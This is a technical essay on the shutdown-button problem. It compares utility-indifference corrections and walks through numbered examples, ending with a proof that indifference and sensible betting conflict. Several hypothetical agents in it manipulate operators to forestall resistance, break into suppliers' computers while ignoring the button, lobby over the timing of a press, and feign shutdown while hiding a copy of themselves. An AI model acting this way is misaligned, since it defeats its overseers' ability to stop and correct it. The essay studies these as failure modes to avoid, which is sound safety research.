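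In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong suggested avoiding the circle by calculating the press probability from a separate, fixed distribution over actions. A commenter objected that this distribution may have little to do with how the agent really behaves. If random actions would never make people press the button, the agent will be confident that the button won't be pressed, so it won't bother to look. The proposal also still conditions on the button when it predicts outcomes, so the lottery device works again, as someone pointed out in a later comment.

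### A ticket that almost never pays

Pricing the press correctly does not protect the agent from bets on the press together with its causes. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if people's intention and the button disagree, either because they mean to press it and it stays up, or because they don't and it goes down. Suppose that there is a 0.1 chance that people intend to press, and that q is 0.9, which is the correct weight. Under do(no press), the two disagree if people intend to press, which has probability 0.1. Under do(press), they disagree if people don't, which has probability 0.9. The agent values the ticket at

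0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If the button is otherwise reliable, the ticket pays only when the die overrides what people want, which has probability 0.1ε + 0.9ε = ε. With ε at one in a million, the agent will pay up to 0.18 for a ticket worth 0.000001. Changing the weight q doesn't help, because the agent would pay 0.5 at q = 0.5, and the price falls only to 0.1 as q approaches 1.

Buying the ticket doesn't change the probability of a press, so the ticket is a pure bet, and the agent violates the sane pure bets condition by accepting it. In one respect this agent does worse than the agent with the 2015 correction, which loses on pure bets only when someone presses the button. A seller who charges this agent a little under 0.18 for each of 1,000 tickets makes almost 180 units whether or not anyone presses the button. This is not quite a Dutch book, because the tickets pay out one time in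 a million.

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that Wentworth's subagents have the same problem, because they would bet that the button is independent of the human pressing it. Wentworth replied that corrigible agents can be expected to be inefficient in some ways, but had no argument that this inefficiency is necessary. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that only tries to make money on the agent's internal betting market, using accurate probabilities. Wentworth has no good argument either way about whether this would again give the agent a reason to influence the button.

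The error also affects ordinary planning. In an example from the comments on Olah and Taylor's post, the agent sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose the agent earns 3 for a paperclip followed by a press, 2 for a staple followed by no press, and nothing otherwise. It should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But it treats the coin as irrelevant to the button, so it always makes the paperclip and averages 1.5. The commenter would like an agent that reacts to signs of an approaching shutdown, such as people reaching for the button, without trying to influence them. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that arrived at the same idea independently, ignores a hand moving towards the button and responds only to the press. It also won't avoid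 stepping on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

The agent also doesn't learn from the button afterwards. In the earlier audit example, the probability of a failure is 0.2 beforehand and about 0.027 once the operators have left the button alone. An agent with Taylor's utility function still acts on 0.2, since it cares only about the case where nobody could have pressed the button. It would pay up to 0.2 for cover worth 0.027. After a press it also acts on 0.2, although the true figure is 0.692, so it underestimates the chance that something is wrong just as it begins to shut down. In *Translation counterfactual*, Armstrong identifies this as the main problem with the method: a press forced by chance and a press made by a human are different events, so they generally imply different expected rewards.

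One could move the intervention further back. *Stop button*, another forum post, defines its counterfactuals by whether a human *tries* to press the button. An attempt still moves the button, so an agent designed this way would pay nothing for the disagreement ticket. But it treats attempts as unrelated to their causes, including its own behaviour. Suppose an alarming act would lead people to try to press the button 99% of the time. Someone offers the agent a deal in which it performs the act, then receives 1 if nobody tries and pays 5 if anybody does. At q = 0.9 the agent values the deal at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and performs the act. The true value is 0.01 − 4.95 = −4.94. Wherever the intervention is placed, it breaks the link between some variable and its causes, and someone can offer the agent a bet on that link.

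### Preparing for a button that fails

Taylor's other problem arises even when the agent has no one to bet with. The UN branch of the utility function applies when the die holds the button up. In some of those worlds, people push the button, find that it doesn't work, and may then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent wants to do well under UN in these worlds, so it has a reason to prevent the resistance in advance, for example by psychologically manipulating people.

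Suppose that UN is 100 if nobody interferes and 0 if people destroy the agent, and that there is again a 0.1 chance that people intend to press. Under do(no press), everyone who intends to press fails and turns to bombs, so the agent expects 90. If it can make people unwilling to resist, and doing so lowers UN by 5, it expects 95 from manipulating them. With ε at one in a million, the agent manipulates people every time to prepare for a situation that arises once in ten million times.

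The 2015 correction doesn't create this incentive. If the button wasn't pressed, people almost certainly didn't want it pressed, so the agent expects no resistance and keeps its 5 units. Operators could promise not to use force if the button fails, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method records a more general suspicion that an agent reasoning by intervention might give the actual world a probability of zero or close to it. With the die, the agent does this, because it gives no weight to the worlds in which people control the button.

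### The human check at the concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke define causal counterfactuals more generally. The designer wants the agent to follow one reward, R1, if an event X happens and another, R0, if it doesn't, although the agent can influence X. They introduce two auxiliary events, Y1 and Y0, that it cannot influence. Whatever the agent does, Y1 is never more probable than X, and Y0 is never more probable than the absence of X. The agent must never be able to rule out both, and its reward is

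Y0 · R0 + Y1 · R1,

where each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If X is certain whatever the agent does, Y0 has probability zero, so only R1 matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then maximises R1, and that it maximises R0 if X is certain not to happen. For the shutdown button, X is a press and the sides b and a of Taylor's die play the parts of Y1 and Y0.

They apply the method to the concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. X is the event that an attendee has no wristband, Y0 the event that a human checks an attendee who is old enough, and Y1 the event that a human checks one who isn't. Serving a drink now earns 1 under Y0, loses 1 under Y1 and earns 0 if no human checks. The robot still loses 1 for each correction and each request for identification.

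At the entrance, the robot can't change a person's age or whether a human checks them, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands and only tries to avoid corrections. For someone who looks old enough, the probability of a correction is 1/300 if the robot gives a wristband and 2/300 if it withholds one, so it goes by appearance. At the bar, a wristband means that any check must have found the person old enough. If the person also looked old enough and the robot gave them the wristband, the probability that a check took place is 2/299. Serving a drink is therefore worth 2/299 and carries no risk, so the robot serves it.

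Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same two events to make the robot act as if a human checked everybody. Whether the robot would also bet on the check depends on which part of the reward the bet pays into. Suppose that a bet gains 1 if there is a check and loses 1,000 if there isn't. If the payoffs belong to the drinks reward, which counts only if there is a check, the loss is ignored, so the bet is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the robot accepts. If the payoffs count in full, as the penalties for corrections do, the bet is worth 0.01 − 990 = −989.99 and the robot declines.

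The definition also requires Y0 to be independent of R0, and Y1 of R1. The concert example meets this condition because nobody offers the robot a bet on the check. Once someone does, the drinks reward depends on the check and the theorem no longer applies. A designer who relies on the theorem has to keep such bets away from the agent by other means. Taylor's die has the same weakness. An agent that gives no weight to the case where neither mechanism operates will stake everything it owns on the die landing on a or b. It avoids that wager if it computes do() inside its model, with no physical die to bet on.

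### Correlations used and correlations lost

Conditioning keeps the true connections between the button and the rest of the world, and the agent exploits them. Intervention prevents this by cutting the connections, but the agent then bets as if they didn't exist. The table shows how much five options are worth to an ordinary UN-maximiser, an agent with the 2015 correction and an agent that uses interventions with q = 1 − p. The stakes are worth the same under US as under UN.

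| Option | Ordinary agent | 2015 correction | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip bet at p = 0.5 | −499,999.5 | 1 | −499,999.5 |
| Coin toss with the arm | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Win 1 if the audit passes, lose 30 if it fails | −5.2 | 0.16 | −5.2 |
| Receive 1 if the audit fails and there is no press | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.148 |
| Disagreement ticket | about 0 | about 0 | 0.18 |

The agent that uses interventions is right about the button alone and about the audit alone, but it goes wrong when a payoff depends on both the button and something that influences the button.

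Armstrong wrote *Translation counterfactual* to find a method that keeps the agent's probabilities accurate. In its example, the agent's action raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. To cancel this effect, the agent keeps its normal reward after one press in three, so it still switches rewards in only half of all cases. The agent has no false beliefs about the button to bet on, but a third of the presses don't work.

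## Counterfactuals that count losses in the pressed world

The 2015 correction and the causal counterfactual both make the agent misjudge the worlds where people actually press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two methods that preserve those worlds' true probabilities and any losses the agent has caused in them. In the policy counterfactual, what the agent pursues depends on a hypothetical press. In seamless transition, it depends on a real press, and the agent receives compensation based on its situation when the button is pressed.

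### A hypothetical press

The *policy counterfactual* ties the agent's goal to whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed a default policy, π0, which the designer fixes in advance. For the shutdown button, the utility function is

U = (1 − Y) · UN + Y · US,

where Y is the probability that people would have pressed. To find it, the agent considers every state s in which the world may have started. It works out how likely a press would be from that state under the default policy, and weights the result by how likely the state is, given the history h that the agent has seen:

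Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(press | s, π0).

The agent can learn more about s through its real actions, but those actions cannot change s or π0. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is therefore unriggable.

The agent then maximises an ordinary expectation of U, with true probabilities and no correction term. If US counts paperclips as UN does, the agent loses a million of them on the paperclip bet when the button is really pressed, whatever Y is. At p = 0.5 it values the bet at −499,999.5 and declines. If US does not count paperclips, the agent may accept, for the same reason as the joined agent. The agent also gains nothing by building the arm that presses the button after tails. If nobody would press when the agent just watched the coin, as its default policy prescribes, then Y is 0 whether or not it builds the arm, and the toss is worth 5 either way.

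In the concert example, the default policy is to check everybody's identification. It would be a poor policy to follow, with an expected reward of −1 per attendee, but the robot only has to imagine following it. Y then becomes the probability that the attendee is old enough, and the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But the robot no longer uses the real wristband to decide who gets a drink, so it will serve someone without one if it thinks they are probably old enough.

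The shutdown button stops giving operators control in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the method is not useful if people want the event to give them control over the agent. Suppose one team of operators in ten is wary and would press the button even if the agent kept to its default policy of routine stock-keeping. The other nine press only if the agent does something alarming. Carrying on is worth 10 under UN and 0 under US, and shutting down is worth 0 under UN and 10 under US. If the agent keeps to its routine, it can infer from a press that its operators are wary. Y is then 1 and the agent shuts down. Without a press, Y is 0 and the agent carries on, so its expected utility is 10.

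Now suppose the agent can break into its suppliers' computers. This would raise the value of carrying on from 10 to 12 under UN, but any team would press the button in response. The agent would therefore learn nothing about its operators from the press, and Y would stay at 0.1. After the break-in, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and shutting down is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent breaks in and ignores the button. If the break-in raised the value only to 11, it would be worth 9.9, and the agent would keep to its routine to learn what its operators wanted. The button works while the agent behaves as its default policy would, but may fail when the agent does something alarming, which is when the operators most need it.

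### Compensation at the switch

Armstrong had described a different aim in 2015, an agent that purely maximises one utility function before a change and another one after it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *seamless transition*. They consider an agent that should maximise a reward R up to time t, including by planning for the long term, and a reward R′ afterwards. Let V(R, π, h) be the reward R that the agent expects if it follows policy π after history h, and let V*(R, h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve. Just after the change, the agent receives R′ plus a one-off correction,

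C(R, R′, h_{t+1}) = V*(R, h_{t+1}) − V(R′, π_A, h_{t+1}),

where h_{t+1} is the history up to that point and π_A is the agent's own policy. The first term compensates the agent for the R it could still have earned, and the second removes whatever it expects from R′.

Before the change, the agent does not know h_{t+1}, so it averages over the possibilities. The average of its later expectations of R′ equals its present expectation of R′, so the two cancel. This leaves the average of V*(R, h_{t+1}), the value of acting as the agent does until the change and then pursuing R as well as possible. The agent therefore acts as an R-maximiser that will never change. After the change, C is a fixed number, so the agent maximises R′.

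For the shutdown button, R is UN and R′ is US, and the change happens only if there is a press. If h is the history up to and including the press, the compensation is

C(h) = V*(UN, h) − V(US, π_A, h),

and by the same cancellation the agent's expected utility before the press is

E[U; π] = (1 − p) · E[UN | no press; π] + p · E[V*(UN, h) | press; π].

The 2015 bonus is an average over worlds where the off switch isn't pressed. The new bonus starts from the world where it is pressed, with the coin already on the table and any bets already made.

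Holtman's correction, which judged the simulated gamble by its odds alone, is this same formula. A commenter called Karl had proposed a version for the three-step model in October 2014, under the forum post *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* by Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2014). Karl suggested that the agent choose its first action like a UN-maximiser that expects to keep pursuing UN even after a press.

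The formula also covers cases where the agent's behaviour changes but its reward does not, for example when a person takes over the controls. In *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) defines the compensatory reward for any such change as the difference between the expected value under the old reward and policy and the expected value under the new ones. Some learning algorithms need no compensatory reward. Q-learning, for instance, estimates each action's value on the assumption that the best action follows, so the estimate doesn't change if someone else chooses the next action. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the action that actually follows, so it needs a correction equal to the difference in estimated value between the action it would have taken and the one that replaced it, scaled by the learning rate and the discount for delay.

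### Bets the agent now declines

If the agent loses a bet, its compensation now falls by the amount of the loss. Take Audere's paperclip bet at p = 0.5, with an agent that expects 3,000,000 paperclips if it declines and carries on:

| | Decline | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected UN without a press | 3,000,000 | 3,000,001 |
| Best expected UN from the moment of a press | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected U | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000.5 |

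Accepting the bet is worse by 499,999.5, the same amount as for an ordinary UN-maximiser, so the agent declines. This works even if US does not count paperclips, because the loss is already included in UN.

The arm also adds nothing to the value of the toss. It presses the button after tails, but an agent that carried on from there would still have lost the toss, so the compensation includes nothing for heads. The toss is therefore still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The lottery ticket with its device is worth −0.9, and the bet on the audit is worth −5.2. The ticket that pays when people's intentions and the button disagree is worth almost nothing, because the agent considers the actual press and the people who actually made it.

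In the comments on Soares's post, Armstrong tested a related formula that Soares had suggested, which computes the UN part of the compensation under do(no press). In Armstrong's test, a press is certain, and the agent is offered a deal that takes 1 unit from it and returns 2 if there is no press. With Karl's version, which keeps the actual observation, the agent values the deal at −1 and refuses. Under do(no press), the deal seems to be worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts. Soares agreed that the agent would pay if the deal depended on the state of the button itself. It would refuse a deal that depended on whether people physically pushed the button, since the intervention left their behaviour unchanged.

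### Contracts that depend on later work

The agent still plans as if it will always pursue UN, so it misjudges anything that depends on its own behaviour after a press. Suppose that a customer offers the warehouse agent 10 units to deliver a large order by the end of the month, with a penalty of 1,000 if it misses the deadline. The agent is certain to deliver if it keeps running and certain to miss the deadline if it shuts down. With p = 0.5, the contract is worth

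0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495.

But after a press, the compensation equals what the agent could have expected if it had gone on pursuing UN, and that agent would have delivered the order. The contract therefore seems to be worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10,

and the agent signs. It would sign at any p and for any penalty.

If the contract instead makes the penalty due whenever somebody presses the button, even if the order arrives, the agent counts the penalty and values the contract at −495. The operators lose the same amount under either wording, because a press always means a missed delivery. The agent also allows for ordinary failures. If it had only a 0.9 chance of delivering when left to run, it would value the original contract at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 and refuse it. It assigns zero probability only to being stopped by a press. The random signal in Armstrong's earlier method had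 the same problem with bets on a completed shutdown. Compensation at the switch fixes it only for bets that don't depend on what the agent does next.

The agent in Holtman's car factory makes the same mistake with no customer involved. In one test it can stop work for a step to raise the assembly line's capacity from 10 petrol cars per step to 20. It does this even in the sixth step, giving up 10 petrol cars worth 20 points, although it knows that the press comes next and that it will never use the improved line.

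The agent also turns down a worthwhile improvement. In another test, the improvement in the third step lets it build more electric cars, which are worth 1 point each before and after the press. When the improved output is 20 electric cars per step, the agent declines because it already earns 20 points per step from petrol cars and plans as if it always will, but from the seventh step on it will build only electric cars. With the improvement, it would give up 20 points in the third step and earn 10 extra points in each step after the press. Even with the simulator's discount for delay, the first four of those steps would more than make up for the loss, since 10 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷) is about 22.6.

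### Making the agent prepare for shutdown

The agent still leaves the safeguard out of the construction machinery, because the compensation, like the 2015 correction, subtracts whatever it expects from US.

One of the two repairs Holtman tried is a penalty of 10,000 points in any step when an agent that switched to US would be unable to reach a minimum score. The penalty applies both before a press and in the imagined future that determines the compensation after one, so the agent can't avoid it by changing when the press happens. In the simulation, a physical process will disable electric car production at the tenth step unless the agent prevents it in the third, which means making one fewer car. Without the penalty, the agent does nothing, and production stops after the press. With the penalty, the agent makes one fewer car and keeps production from being disabled.

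But the penalty protects only the minimum, and the agent still does not weigh a loss by its probability. If the minimum is 5, a contract that reduces the expected US after a press from 50 to 6 incurs no penalty, while the agent would almost never accept one that reduces it from 6 to 4, no matter how unlikely a press is.

Holtman's other repair multiplies the whole correction by 0.9, so that some of what happens after a press affects the agent's earlier choices. The agent then makes sure that an assistant machine it builds can be stopped, but it also spends two steps lobbying for the press to come later. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a similar change for another reason. An agent that deleted its own correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so they consider subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′ to give the agent a reason to keep the correction. If the switch depends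 on a button, this also gives the agent a small stake in whether the button is pressed.

A commenter called lackofcheese proposed a better-balanced formula under So8res's post. The agent gives US a fixed weight w and UN a weight of 1 − w. After a press, it receives w times its actual US plus 1 − w times the best UN it could still have achieved. Without a press, it receives 1 − w times its actual UN plus w times the best US it could have achieved. When it chooses its first action, it therefore maximises

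(1 − w) · E[best UN; a1] + w · E[best US; a1],

where both expectations run over all observations with their true probabilities. Karl's proposal is the limit as w approaches zero.

If US counts money as UN does, the agent values the delivery contract at (1 − w) × 10 − w × 1,000. It refuses the contract whenever w is above about 0.0099, and at w = 0.5 it values the contract correctly, at −495. It also installs the safeguard on the machinery for any w above 1 in 1,001. The agent values bets on the press itself correctly at any w, because both terms use their true probability. Its as-if probability is p for these bets and w for bets on its own shutdown.

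The weight w has to stay fixed, or the agent would have a reason to influence it. If w is 0.5 but the true probability of a press is 0.001, the agent refuses the delivery contract even though it is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. As with Taylor's die, the designer limits the largest loss by choosing w, but this agent keeps the correlations between the button and its causes.

### A reward for carrying on

Because the compensation depends on what the agent could earn by carrying on after a press, someone can sell it a promise about exactly that. Suppose that a stranger asks for 1 unit now, and promises to pay 1,000 if somebody presses the button and the agent fills its next order anyway. At p = 0.5 the agent with full compensation values this promise at

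0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499.

The stranger will never have to pay, because the condition isn't met without a press and the agent shuts down after one. This single contract therefore guarantees the agent a loss of 1 unit. Nobody could impose such a loss on the agent with the 2015 correction through pure bets. The stranger may have to place 1,000 units with a third party to make the promise credible, but will get them all back.

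Once the agent has secured the promise, it also wants the button to be pressed. It values the promise at 999 if it can make a press certain, so it would give up almost 500 units to guarantee one. The compensation no longer makes it indifferent, because UN now depends on the button. A fixed weight w shrinks the value of the promise by a factor of 1 − w but does not remove it.

Holtman notes that the correction does not cancel an incentive already in the normal reward. In a simulation where pressing or disabling the button changes car production for one step, the agent does neither if production falls by 1%, and is willing to do either if it rises by 1%. Holtman recommends making interference with the button expensive. That would stop an agent that gains only 1%, but a stranger who will never have to pay can promise the agent enough to outweigh the expense.

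The agent can also rig the other half of the correction. Holtman's version subtracts the reward that an agent with only US as its reward function would expect, but the real agent's function also contains UN and the correction. The real agent can therefore gain from a device that reads its reward function and slows production only if that function is US alone. The device never affects the real agent, but it lowers the amount that the correction subtracts. In the simulation, the agent stops work to build such a device and then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and removes it by redefining the imagined agent so that no device can tell it from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula avoids the problem because their model of the world contains no reward function for a device to read.

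### People who would fight back

The imagined agent keeps acting in a world where people have just told it to stop. They may use force against it, and V*(UN, h) includes their response because V* is an expectation about the real world after they press the off switch.

This brings back the second problem in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor's post about the die. Keep the numbers from the previous section: a UN of 100 undisturbed, 0 if people destroy the agent, and a 0.1 chance that they want to press the button. Suppose that they would bomb any agent that ignored a press. The compensation after a press is then based on a UN of 0, so the agent expects

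0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

If the agent can manipulate people into neither pressing the button nor fighting, losing 5 units of utility in the process, it expects 95, so it manipulates them. With Taylor's die, the agent was preparing for a conflict that would arise once in ten million times, but here the conflict would never arise, because the real agent shuts down when people press the button.

The agent is also no longer indifferent to the press. Its utility is 0 with a press and 100 without one, so it will give up some utility to distract its operators, as the joined agent did. Holtman's simulations could not reveal this, because the people in the factory's world only press the button and would not interfere with an agent that kept building petrol cars. In discussing self-sabotage, Holtman considers a mechanism that detects and punishes such an agent, and notes that the agent has no reason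 to build one, since it would only lower the compensation. But people who are prepared to use force are already such a mechanism, and the agent has a reason to disarm them.

The agent can also prepare in other ways. V* assumes the best available policy, which may be to pretend to shut down and continue in secret. If this would succeed 60% of the time, the agent expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, and no longer gains by manipulating people when doing so lowers its utility by 5. But if it can ensure success by hiding a copy of itself beforehand, which lowers its utility by 2, it expects 98 and makes the copy. After a press, it would stop pursuing UN and no longer need the copy for that purpose. Whether it then tells its operators about the copy, or deletes it, depends on how well they wrote US.

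A designer could calculate the compensation as if nobody would resist, for instance by assuming that everyone is content with the agent when the button is pressed. The agent would then have no reason to manipulate people, but it would accept bad bets on whether they are content. Suppose a bet gains 1 if they are content and loses 1,000 if they are not, and they press the button exactly when they are not. If the two cases are equally likely, the bet's expected value is −499.5, but the agent values it at 1 because it calculates as if discontented operators were content.

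### Bob's walk through London

In 2025 a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* discussed indifference with a known tweak, which is to compensate the agent when its goal is switched. The commenter wrote that this "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the switch. The commenter had first published the idea as a separate post, but withdrew it after learning that it was very similar to Armstrong's.

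The comment explains it with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it, a device calculates how long Bob would need to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his payment so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. The device uses traffic conditions at the time of the press, though these may change during the day. The whole rule can be part of Bob's utility function from the start, so the button doesn't need to calculate anything.

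The idea does answer the objection the commenter was responding to, in which an agent terrifies its user after every setback. If Bob takes a wrong turn and then gets Alice to press the button, the device starts from the wrong turn, so he recovers nothing.

Bob is indifferent to the button, though, only if walking on to Tower Bridge would be worth the same to him after a press as without one. That is true in the example, because nobody cares whether he obeys. But if Alice would have him held for an hour for ignoring her, a press would lower his expected reward at the bridge, and therefore his compensated reward, by £60, and he would pay up to that amount to prevent it. If a stranger had instead promised him £100 for turning up at the bridge after Alice had redirected him, he would want her to press. The claim that he is indifferent is therefore correct only if a press changes nothing that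 matters to the old goal, apart from the agent's pursuit of it. That condition will probably not hold in practice, because people who care enough to install a shutdown button are likely to act if the agent ignores it.

The claim fails even under a weaker standard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, even if it gives an incentive to cause them. Under this definition, the stranger's promise is not a problem, but the threat of an hour's detention is, because it gives Bob a reason to keep Alice away from her button.

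The comment doesn't claim that Bob bets sensibly, and even notes that he wouldn't spend one extra minute on a route that passes near both places. For the same reason, he would take £1 to promise to be at Tower Bridge on time and agree to forfeit £1,000 if he wasn't, however likely Alice was to send him to St Paul's.

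## The proof that indifference and sensible betting conflict

Each correction so far has at least one of two faults. An agent with the 2015 correction won't give anything up just to change the probability of a press, but it accepts the paperclip bet at any odds. An agent with compensation at the switch declines that bet, but a stranger's promise can make it want the button pressed. Audere proved in 2023 that no agent can avoid both faults in every situation unless its preferences are circular.

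### The two conditions

The *sane pure bets condition* applies to actions that give the press the same probability. For any two actions A and B,

if P(press | A) = P(press | B) and E(UN | A) > E(UN | B), the agent prefers A to B.

The *weak indifference condition* applies whatever the two actions do to that probability. For any A and B,

if E(UN | A, press) > E(UN | B, press) and E(UN | A, no press) > E(UN | B, no press), the agent prefers A to B.

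Audere derives both from the demands that Soares and colleagues made of a combined utility function. They wanted the agent to maximise UN in all other respects, and if a choice doesn't affect the button, there seems to be no reason to accept less expected UN. They also wanted the agent to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. If B is worse than A both with and without a press, B's only possible advantage is a different probability of a press, so an agent that chooses B accepts a worse result in either case to change that probability. An ordinary UN-maximiser does make this trade, for example when it distracts its operators to keep itself running.

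Both conditions have to measure results in UN. If they used the agent's own combined function U, any agent that maximises U would satisfy the sane pure bets condition automatically, even one that takes the paperclip bet.

### Northland and Southland

The proof consists of one decision problem. Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. A courier will take its bet to one of the countries. The courier is also a very persuasive peacemaker who will urge the king there to surrender, so whichever country the courier visits will probably lose. The courier charges a small danger fee to carry a bet that the other country will win.

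In the names of the four actions, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on:

| Action | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.0 = 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |
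| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8 |

With the war's outcome in place of the press, the two conditions force four preferences:

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance, and NS has the higher expected payoff. By the sane pure bets condition, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS pays 0.1 more than NS whoever wins. By the weak indifference condition, the agent prefers SS to NS.
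3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected payoff, so the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN pays 0.1 more than SN whoever wins, so the agent prefers NN to SN.

The four preferences form a circle, so whichever action the agent picks, it prefers another. Someone could also use this circle to make money from the agent before the courier leaves, which philosophers call a money pump. Each preference is strong enough that the agent would pay 0.05 to switch, so after four switches it would be back where it started and 0.2 poorer.

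A commenter on Audere's post applied the story to shutdown. Northland's victory stands for no shutdown, and Southland's for shutdown. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, so evaluators will probably shut the agent down. A bet on Northland stands for building factories and labs that would need careful winding down, and a bet on Southland for doing work that anyone can interrupt without real harm.

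In this version, the agent with the 2015 correction looks only at the payoffs if Northland wins. It ranks NN first at 1.0, then SN, SS and NS. So it builds factories while acting in a way that gives it a 90% chance of being shut down. Its expected payoff is 0.1, when it could have been 0.8. It violates only the preference for NS over NN. The ordinary maximiser ranks NS and SN equally, above the other two, and violates both preferences that come from weak indifference.

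An agent that gives the two outcomes fixed weights does no better. Let q be the weight on Northland's victory and 1 − q the weight on Southland's. This agent always satisfies weak indifference, because an action that pays more in both cases scores higher at any q between 0 and 1. It values NN at q and NS at 0.9 − q, so it prefers NS only if q is below 0.45. It values SS at 1 − q and SN at q − 0.1, so it prefers SN only if q is above 0.55. No single q meets both conditions, so to bet sensibly the agent needs a low q when the courier goes north and a high q when the courier goes south. But if q changes with the destination, the agent has a reason to care where the courier goes.

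Audere extends the result to any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, since one can build a similar problem around some event. If that event has to be the press, UN must also be able to take different values both after a press and without one. The proof would not cover a UN that is always zero after a press, because no action could then do better than another given a press, so weak indifference would never apply.

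### The sure-thing principle without its proviso

The weak indifference condition looks like common sense, and it closely resembles a principle Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells Savage's example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

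The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the example to an election for mayor. In his version, the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances, and that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. The property is a good purchase after the election, whoever has won, but may be a terrible one before it. Pearl therefore restricts the principle to cases where both acts give the event the same probability.

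With that restriction, weak indifference would follow from the sane pure bets condition and there would be no conflict. Weak indifference adds something only when the agent's choice changes the probability of a press, which is where the sure-thing principle fails. Thorstad describes a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying or he won't, and that in both cases he will wish he had kept the money, so he shouldn't pay. This is bad reasoning because not paying makes jail more likely, but designers who want indifference want the agent to reason the same way about its button.

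The condition as Audere states it also has a flaw. Pearl describes how better detection of an illness can raise the average lifespan of both the sick and the healthy, even if treatment doesn't improve, because it moves people with mild cases from the healthy group to the sick group. Moving worlds between groups can have the same effect. Suppose three equally likely worlds are worth 0, 5 and 10 under UN, and the operators will press the button only in the worst. The average is 0 with a press and 7.5 without one. If the agent arranges for a press in the middle world as well, the averages rise to 2.5 and 10, although no world is worth more than before. The weak indifference condition then requires the agent to give up almost 2.5 units, if necessary, to arrange the press in the middle world.

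An agent that reasons by causal counterfactuals would pay nothing for this, because all three worlds still count under do(no press). The agent that uses "given a press" and "given no press" therefore violates a condition that Audere regards as necessary for robust indifference. Replacing those terms with do(press) and do(no press) removes the flaw. The impossibility remains, because the payoffs in the Northland problem depend only on the winner, the bet and the fee, and would be the same if an outside intervention decided the war.

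### Whether a suitable third action exists

Audere also argues for weak indifference from a condition that is easier to accept. Suppose two actions have the same expected UN given a press and the same expected UN given no press. They can then differ only in how likely they make a press, so an agent that doesn't care about the press should be indifferent between them.

Audere shows that this *intuitive indifference condition*, together with sane pure bets, implies weak indifference. Take any A that does better than B both with and without a press. Construct a third action, C, that has B's probability of a press and A's two conditional expectations. Let p be the probability that B and C share. Then

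E(UN | C) − E(UN | B) = p · [E(UN | A, press) − E(UN | B, press)] + (1 − p) · [E(UN | A, no press) − E(UN | B, no press)].

Both brackets are positive, so the agent prefers C to B by the sane pure bets condition. It is indifferent between A and C by the intuitive condition. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer A to B, as weak indifference requires.

A commenter asked how to construct C. This is easy in the war example. If A is SS and B is NS, C is a trip to Northland with a bet on Southland for which the courier waives the fee. More generally, C can be B plus a gift whose size depends on whether there is a press. The gift must not affect the press, which is possible if it is delivered long after the button has been pressed or left alone, like the paperclips in Audere's sealed container. The gift must also count toward UN. If UN measured only how relaxed the operators are on the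 day they decide about the button, any gift that raised it would probably change the chance of a press too.

When nobody offers C, it is only hypothetical, and the argument needs a further assumption that Thorstad calls menu-independence. This means that the agent ranks two options the same way whatever else is available. Without this assumption, an agent might prefer A to B when C is available and B to A when it isn't.

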